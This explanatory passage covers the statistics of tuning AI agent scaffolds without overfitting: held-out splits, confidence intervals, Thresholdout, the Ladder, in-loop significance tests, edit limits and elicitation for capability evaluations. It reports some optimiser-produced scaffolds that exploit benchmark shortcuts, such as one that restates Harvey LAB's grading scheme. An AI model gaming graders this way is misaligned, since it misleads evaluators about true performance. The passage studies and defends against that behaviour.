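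When a language model grades the results, regrading them with a model from another company can help check whether the gain depends on the first model's biases. Lumer and colleagues did this on 12 test tasks and found a gain of 0.129 with the outside judge and 0.069 with their own. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but there is no sign that their own judges inflated the gain.

The main result is the average paired difference with a 95% interval. A bootstrap can produce the interval. It draws the test groups at random with replacement, recalculates the gain, repeats this thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. It should draw whole groups rather than single runs, because repeated runs of one task are too alike to count as independent evidence.

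The interval covers luck in the test tasks but not luck in the search, and measuring that requires running more searches. In Lumer and colleagues' three searches, the test gain ranged from 0.079 to 0.130, and the difference between the validation gain and the test gain ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. A single search can therefore be misleading about how much an optimiser overfits.

### An example from split to verdict

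Suppose the company has 200 questions about the workbooks of 40 branches, five for each branch. It assigns ten branches to the search set, ten to the validation set and twenty to the test set. The plan allows 20 candidates, with one run per search question and two per validation question. The company selects the candidate with the highest validation score, unless the starting scaffold scores at least as high. It will adopt the selected candidate if the whole interval for the test gain is above zero and the candidate uses at most 20% more tokens than the starting scaffold.

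The winning scaffold raises the search score from 60% to 78% and the validation score by 12 points. The company freezes it, then runs it and the starting scaffold twice on each of the 100 test questions. The starting scaffold succeeds in 120 of 200 runs and the tuned one in 136, a held-out gain of 8 points.

Each test branch has ten runs per scaffold. The tuned scaffold passes three more runs than the starting one in one branch, two more in five branches and one more in seven. Four branches show no difference, two lose one run and one loses two. The average is 0.8 runs per branch, with a sample standard deviation of 1.24. For 20 branches, the 95% multiplier from the t distribution is 2.09, so the interval is

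$$0.8 \pm 2.09 \times \frac{1.24}{\sqrt{20}} = 0.8 \pm 0.58$$

runs out of ten, or about 2 to 14 points.

The winner uses 6% more tokens, so it meets both conditions and the company adopts it. Retention is −10 points, so the scaffold overfitted and lost more than half of its search gain, but it is still better than the one it replaces. The company should expect a gain of about 8 points on new branches, and can't rule out one as small as 2. It can't conclude anything from this test about another company's workbooks or another model.

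### Using the same test set again

If the interval had run from −3 to 9 points, the company would be tempted to adjust the scaffold and test again. A useless scaffold has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above zero. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 12% with five useless scaffolds and 40% with twenty. If the developer also reads the failed test runs between attempts, the test set has become a search set, and another test requires new tasks.

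Statisticians have designed procedures for checking many versions against one held-out set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe one called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Applied to scaffold gains, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and adds random noise to the threshold.
2. The developer submits a scaffold, and the procedure calculates its gain on the search set and on the held-out set.
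3. If the two gains differ by less than the noisy threshold, with fresh noise added for each comparison, the procedure returns the search gain.
4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out gain with noise added, reduces $B$ by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When $B$ reaches zero, the procedure stops answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single held-out task, so the developer can't gradually fit the scaffold to those tasks. The guarantee assumes that the held-out tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, that every answer comes from an average over tasks, and that the developer sees nothing else. For an error of at most $\tau$, the number of tasks needed is proportional to $1/\tau^2$. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions and, when the budget $B$ is large, roughly with the square root of $B$. A developer can therefore submit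 many scaffolds, as long as few of them overfit.

With 100 tasks, the threshold must be set too high to be useful. If noise changes 20% of the outcomes between single runs, the difference between the search and test gains in the company's example has a standard error of about 7 points. Limiting false alarms to about 5% would then require a threshold of about 14 points. The winner's gain fell by 10 points from search to test, which is less than the threshold, so Thresholdout would probably have returned the search gain of 18 points.

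Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which they designed for the public leaderboards of machine-learning contests, is simpler. It displays the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the display doesn't change. It too assumes independent tasks. Its error for $k$ submissions and $n$ tasks is of order

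$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Ignoring the constant, this is 11 points for 20 submissions and 10,000 tasks, but 42 points for 100 tasks.

The Ladder works because the displayed score can change only a few times, so there are few possible sequences of scores for the developer to react to. The earlier bound for candidates fixed in advance can be used to compare the Ladder with other kinds of feedback. If the developer's choices depend only on the feedback, the bound has to cover every scaffold that some sequence of feedback could lead to. The table gives the resulting 95% bound on score error for 100 independent tasks.

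| What the developer learns | Possible scaffolds | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, 20 checks | about $10^{38}$ | 68 points |
| Yes or no, 20 checks | about 1 million | 30 points |
| Ladder display, 10-point steps from 60%, 20 checks | about 42,500 | 27 points |
| "Not yet", stopping at the first pass, up to 20 checks | 20 | 18 points |
| One check | 1 | 14 points |

At this size, the Ladder hardly improves on plain yes-or-no answers, and its 10-point steps hide every smaller gain. Stopping at the first pass works better because every earlier check must have failed, which leaves only one possible history of results. A company with 100 tasks can therefore run a few checks this way if it sets the number in advance and uses a stricter interval. In the worked example, planning for up to five checks would require 99% intervals, which widens the margin from 6 points to 8.

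### Requiring more than a lucky rise

Controls inside the loop can reduce how much overfitting reaches the final test. Luo and colleagues compare each candidate with its parent on the same search tasks, with three runs per task. If $\hat\Delta$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences over $n$ tasks, the candidate must satisfy

$$z = \frac{\hat\Delta}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}} \ge 1.96.$$

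The loop also confirms that the new code ran. One rejected edit, meant to compact the context, had never been triggered, but a rule that accepts any rise in score would have kept it. From the candidates that pass, a bank keeps the best scaffold for each combination of the part changed and the failure addressed. The proposer can then combine repairs from different scaffolds in the bank.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the search gain was 13.7 points and the test gain was 11.2, for an average retention of −2.6 points. Six of the seven test gains were significant. The exception was the gain on SWE-bench, which was measured on only 26 test tasks. These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the significance test.

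In an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2, removing the significance test did not change the final scaffold's test score, but two useless candidates entered the bank, and the loop ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of stopping after 10. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an optimiser run for comparison, shows the danger of having no such test more clearly. On the LiveCode programming tasks, it chose a candidate that had scored 73.3% in a single run on 15 tasks. When Luo and colleagues evaluated the candidate again, it scored 53.3%.

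A strict test also rejects some good scaffolds. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* reports that the scaffold that gained about 9 points on the Terminal-Bench test set had a $z$ of only 1.60 on its 53 search tasks. The threshold of 1.96 would have rejected it on that comparison. Useless scaffolds can also pass by luck, and if 20 of them are tested, there is still a 40% chance that at least one passes.

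### Limiting what each round can change

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits which edits the tuning loop can make and which it accepts. A candidate may combine three or four changes in the first rounds but only one in the last. A second model reads each edit before it runs and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The loop estimates the noise in scores by running the unchanged scaffold repeatedly, and rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than this noise.

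A candidate that uses more tokens must show a larger gain. On Terminal-Bench, a candidate whose gain exceeds the noise may use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for every extra success in 178 runs. One candidate had seven extra successes, which set its limit at 185%, so the loop accepted it even though it used 130% more tokens. A candidate whose gain is within the noise needs some other merit, such as using fewer tokens or adding a kind of component the loop has never accepted before. The loop also gives the proposer a list of components that have recently produced no gain, with instructions to remove them.

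Xia and colleagues tuned scaffolds on 120 legal tasks from Harvey LAB and tested them on 40 others. They then tried the scaffolds on three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

| Scaffold | Search tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Tuned without controls | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
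| Acceptance rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| All controls | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The four tuned scaffolds score almost the same on the held-out legal tasks from Harvey LAB, between 88.7 and 89.2. On the other benchmarks, the scaffold with all controls gained 3.9 points and the one with none gained 0.6. A developer who tested only on Harvey LAB would have concluded that the controls made no difference.

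A scaffold from Meta-Harness scored 93.0 on the search tasks and 89.2 on the held-out legal tasks, but gained only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. Its 730-word working method repeats Harvey LAB's grading scheme, including the fact that the grader reads only the finished file. This advice helps with any task in Harvey LAB but is less useful elsewhere.

The result for the full set of controls is fairly solid, because a second search scored 43.7 on the other benchmarks. The published confidence intervals are harder to trust. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the scaffold tuned on Terminal-Bench gained 1.8 points with an interval from 1.1 to 4.0, but a bootstrapped average over hundreds of tasks should give a nearly symmetrical interval. The incomplete versions in the table appear to come from one search each, so the separate effects of the two groups of controls are uncertain.

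The noise estimate for Terminal-Bench, 3 successes in 178 runs (1.7 points), may also be too low. If noise changes 20% of outcomes between two evaluations, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points. An edit with no effect would then appear to raise the score by more than 1.7 points about 30% of the time.

There is little direct evidence that the screening step works. In the Terminal-Bench search, the second model read 38 candidates and rejected one, because the candidate's label named the wrong component. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a similar screen, in which a separate model looks for copied questions and answers and limits the number of new examples. But a scaffold produced by a reduced version of that optimiser lost most of its gain when Zhu and colleagues removed the shortcuts from their benchmark.

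Xu instead limits the scaffold's size, allowing 500 new lines of code in the first round and 100 in the fifth. He added the limit after scaffolds in earlier trials filled up with patterns that fit only individual tasks, but he didn't run a controlled comparison.

### Stopping the search early

A search may find general fixes first and then overfit to what remains of the search set. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tuned scaffolds for simulated robots over ten rounds. It reports that in several runs, the search score held steady or rose in later rounds while the held-out score levelled off or fell.

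Stopping where the held-out score is highest makes the held-out set a validation set. EMHO's main results have this problem because they give the best score that any round reached on each set. For navigation with the larger model, the held-out average rose from 66.0% to 75.3%. The percentages are consistent with 30 held-out episodes for each of five kinds of task. If 40% of the episodes were as uncertain as a coin toss, the best of ten equally good scaffolds would score about 9 points too high, nearly as much as the published gain.

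Validation scores can instead determine the round at which to stop, but if the validation set is small, the search may stop at a score that was high by chance. In Lumer and colleagues' first search, validation reward reached 0.874 and then fell to 0.805 and 0.840 for the two longest candidates. With 24 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.06, so both drops could be noise. None of these studies compares a fixed stopping rule with a full search, so early stopping is a plausible precaution with little direct evidence.

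### Hidden and refreshed tasks

Developers can't copy answers from a hidden test set as they can from a public one, and an outside evaluator can limit how often each developer uses the hidden set. ARC-AGI-3 has private games besides its 25 public ones, so a scaffold built for the public games can be tested on the private ones. But hidden tasks wouldn't reveal a shortcut that works across a whole benchmark, such as a rule that suits Harvey LAB's grader.

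Fresh tasks also limit how much a search can adapt to any one set. In the loop Xu ran, which used each task only once, the scaffold at the start of a round has not been tuned on that round's tasks, so its score on them is a held-out score until the proposer reads the traces. To measure the gain from tuning, the developer also has to run the scaffold the search began with on the same tasks.

The drawback is that the proposer can learn from each task only once. The company also needs a continuing supply of tasks. It could write new questions every quarter, move the old test questions into the search set, and rerun the starting scaffold on each new test set.

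### Testing a model with an untuned scaffold

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a model because its scaffold is poor. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and it matters especially in tests for dangerous capabilities.

In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B often used up its output token limit on reasoning and returned nothing. The tuned scaffold, which includes a recovery step for this failure, raised success on the LiveCode test tasks from 58.1% to 71.8%. Raising the token limit alone would not have been enough. On the training tasks, *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* reports a gain of 6.5 points from a limit 16 times as large and 14.8 points from the recovery step.

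Comparing models on one tuned scaffold isn't fair either. On competition mathematics, the scaffold changes made for Qwen3.6-27B lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 1.5 points, while a change that made Gemini reason more raised it by 15.3 points. A ranking based on the Qwen scaffold would have underrated Gemini.

Evaluators can tune a scaffold for each model on development tasks, using the same tuning budget for each, and then run each scaffold once on separate test tasks without further changes. Reading failed development runs helps them decide when to stop tuning. Empty answers, crashes and timeouts suggest that the scaffold still needs work, while well-executed runs that end in wrong answers are more likely to reflect the model's own limits.

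### What each check detects and costs

| Check | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same groups | Rules for single tasks, inflated search scores | Details shared within a group, benchmark-wide shortcuts | Tasks that tuning can't use |
| New groups | Also rules about one workbook or repository | Patterns shared by the whole benchmark | Wider intervals for the same number of tasks |
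| Another benchmark | Rules fitted to one benchmark or its grader | Which difference caused a loss | A second set of tasks, tools and graders |
| Changed presentation | Dependence on incidental formats | Patterns nobody thought to change | Extra runs of both scaffolds |
| Compute-matched baseline | Gains from extra attempts | Task-specific rules | More runs of the starting scaffold |
| Repeated searches | Luck in one search | Faults common to every search | The full search budget each time |
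| Significance test inside the loop | Many lucky edits | Rules that really do help, but only on search tasks | More runs per candidate, some good edits lost |
| Reading edits before running them | Copied names and answers | Shortcuts that look like general advice | A model call per edit, some false rejections |
| Thresholdout or the Ladder | Gradual fitting to a reused test set | Small losses and gains | Thousands of tasks for useful precision |
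| Hidden or fresh tasks | Copied test answers, fitting to old tasks | Patterns that new tasks share with old ones | A steady supply of new tasks |
| Tuning a scaffold for each model | Models underrated because of a poor scaffold | Abilities the search failed to bring out | A search per model, separate development tasks |
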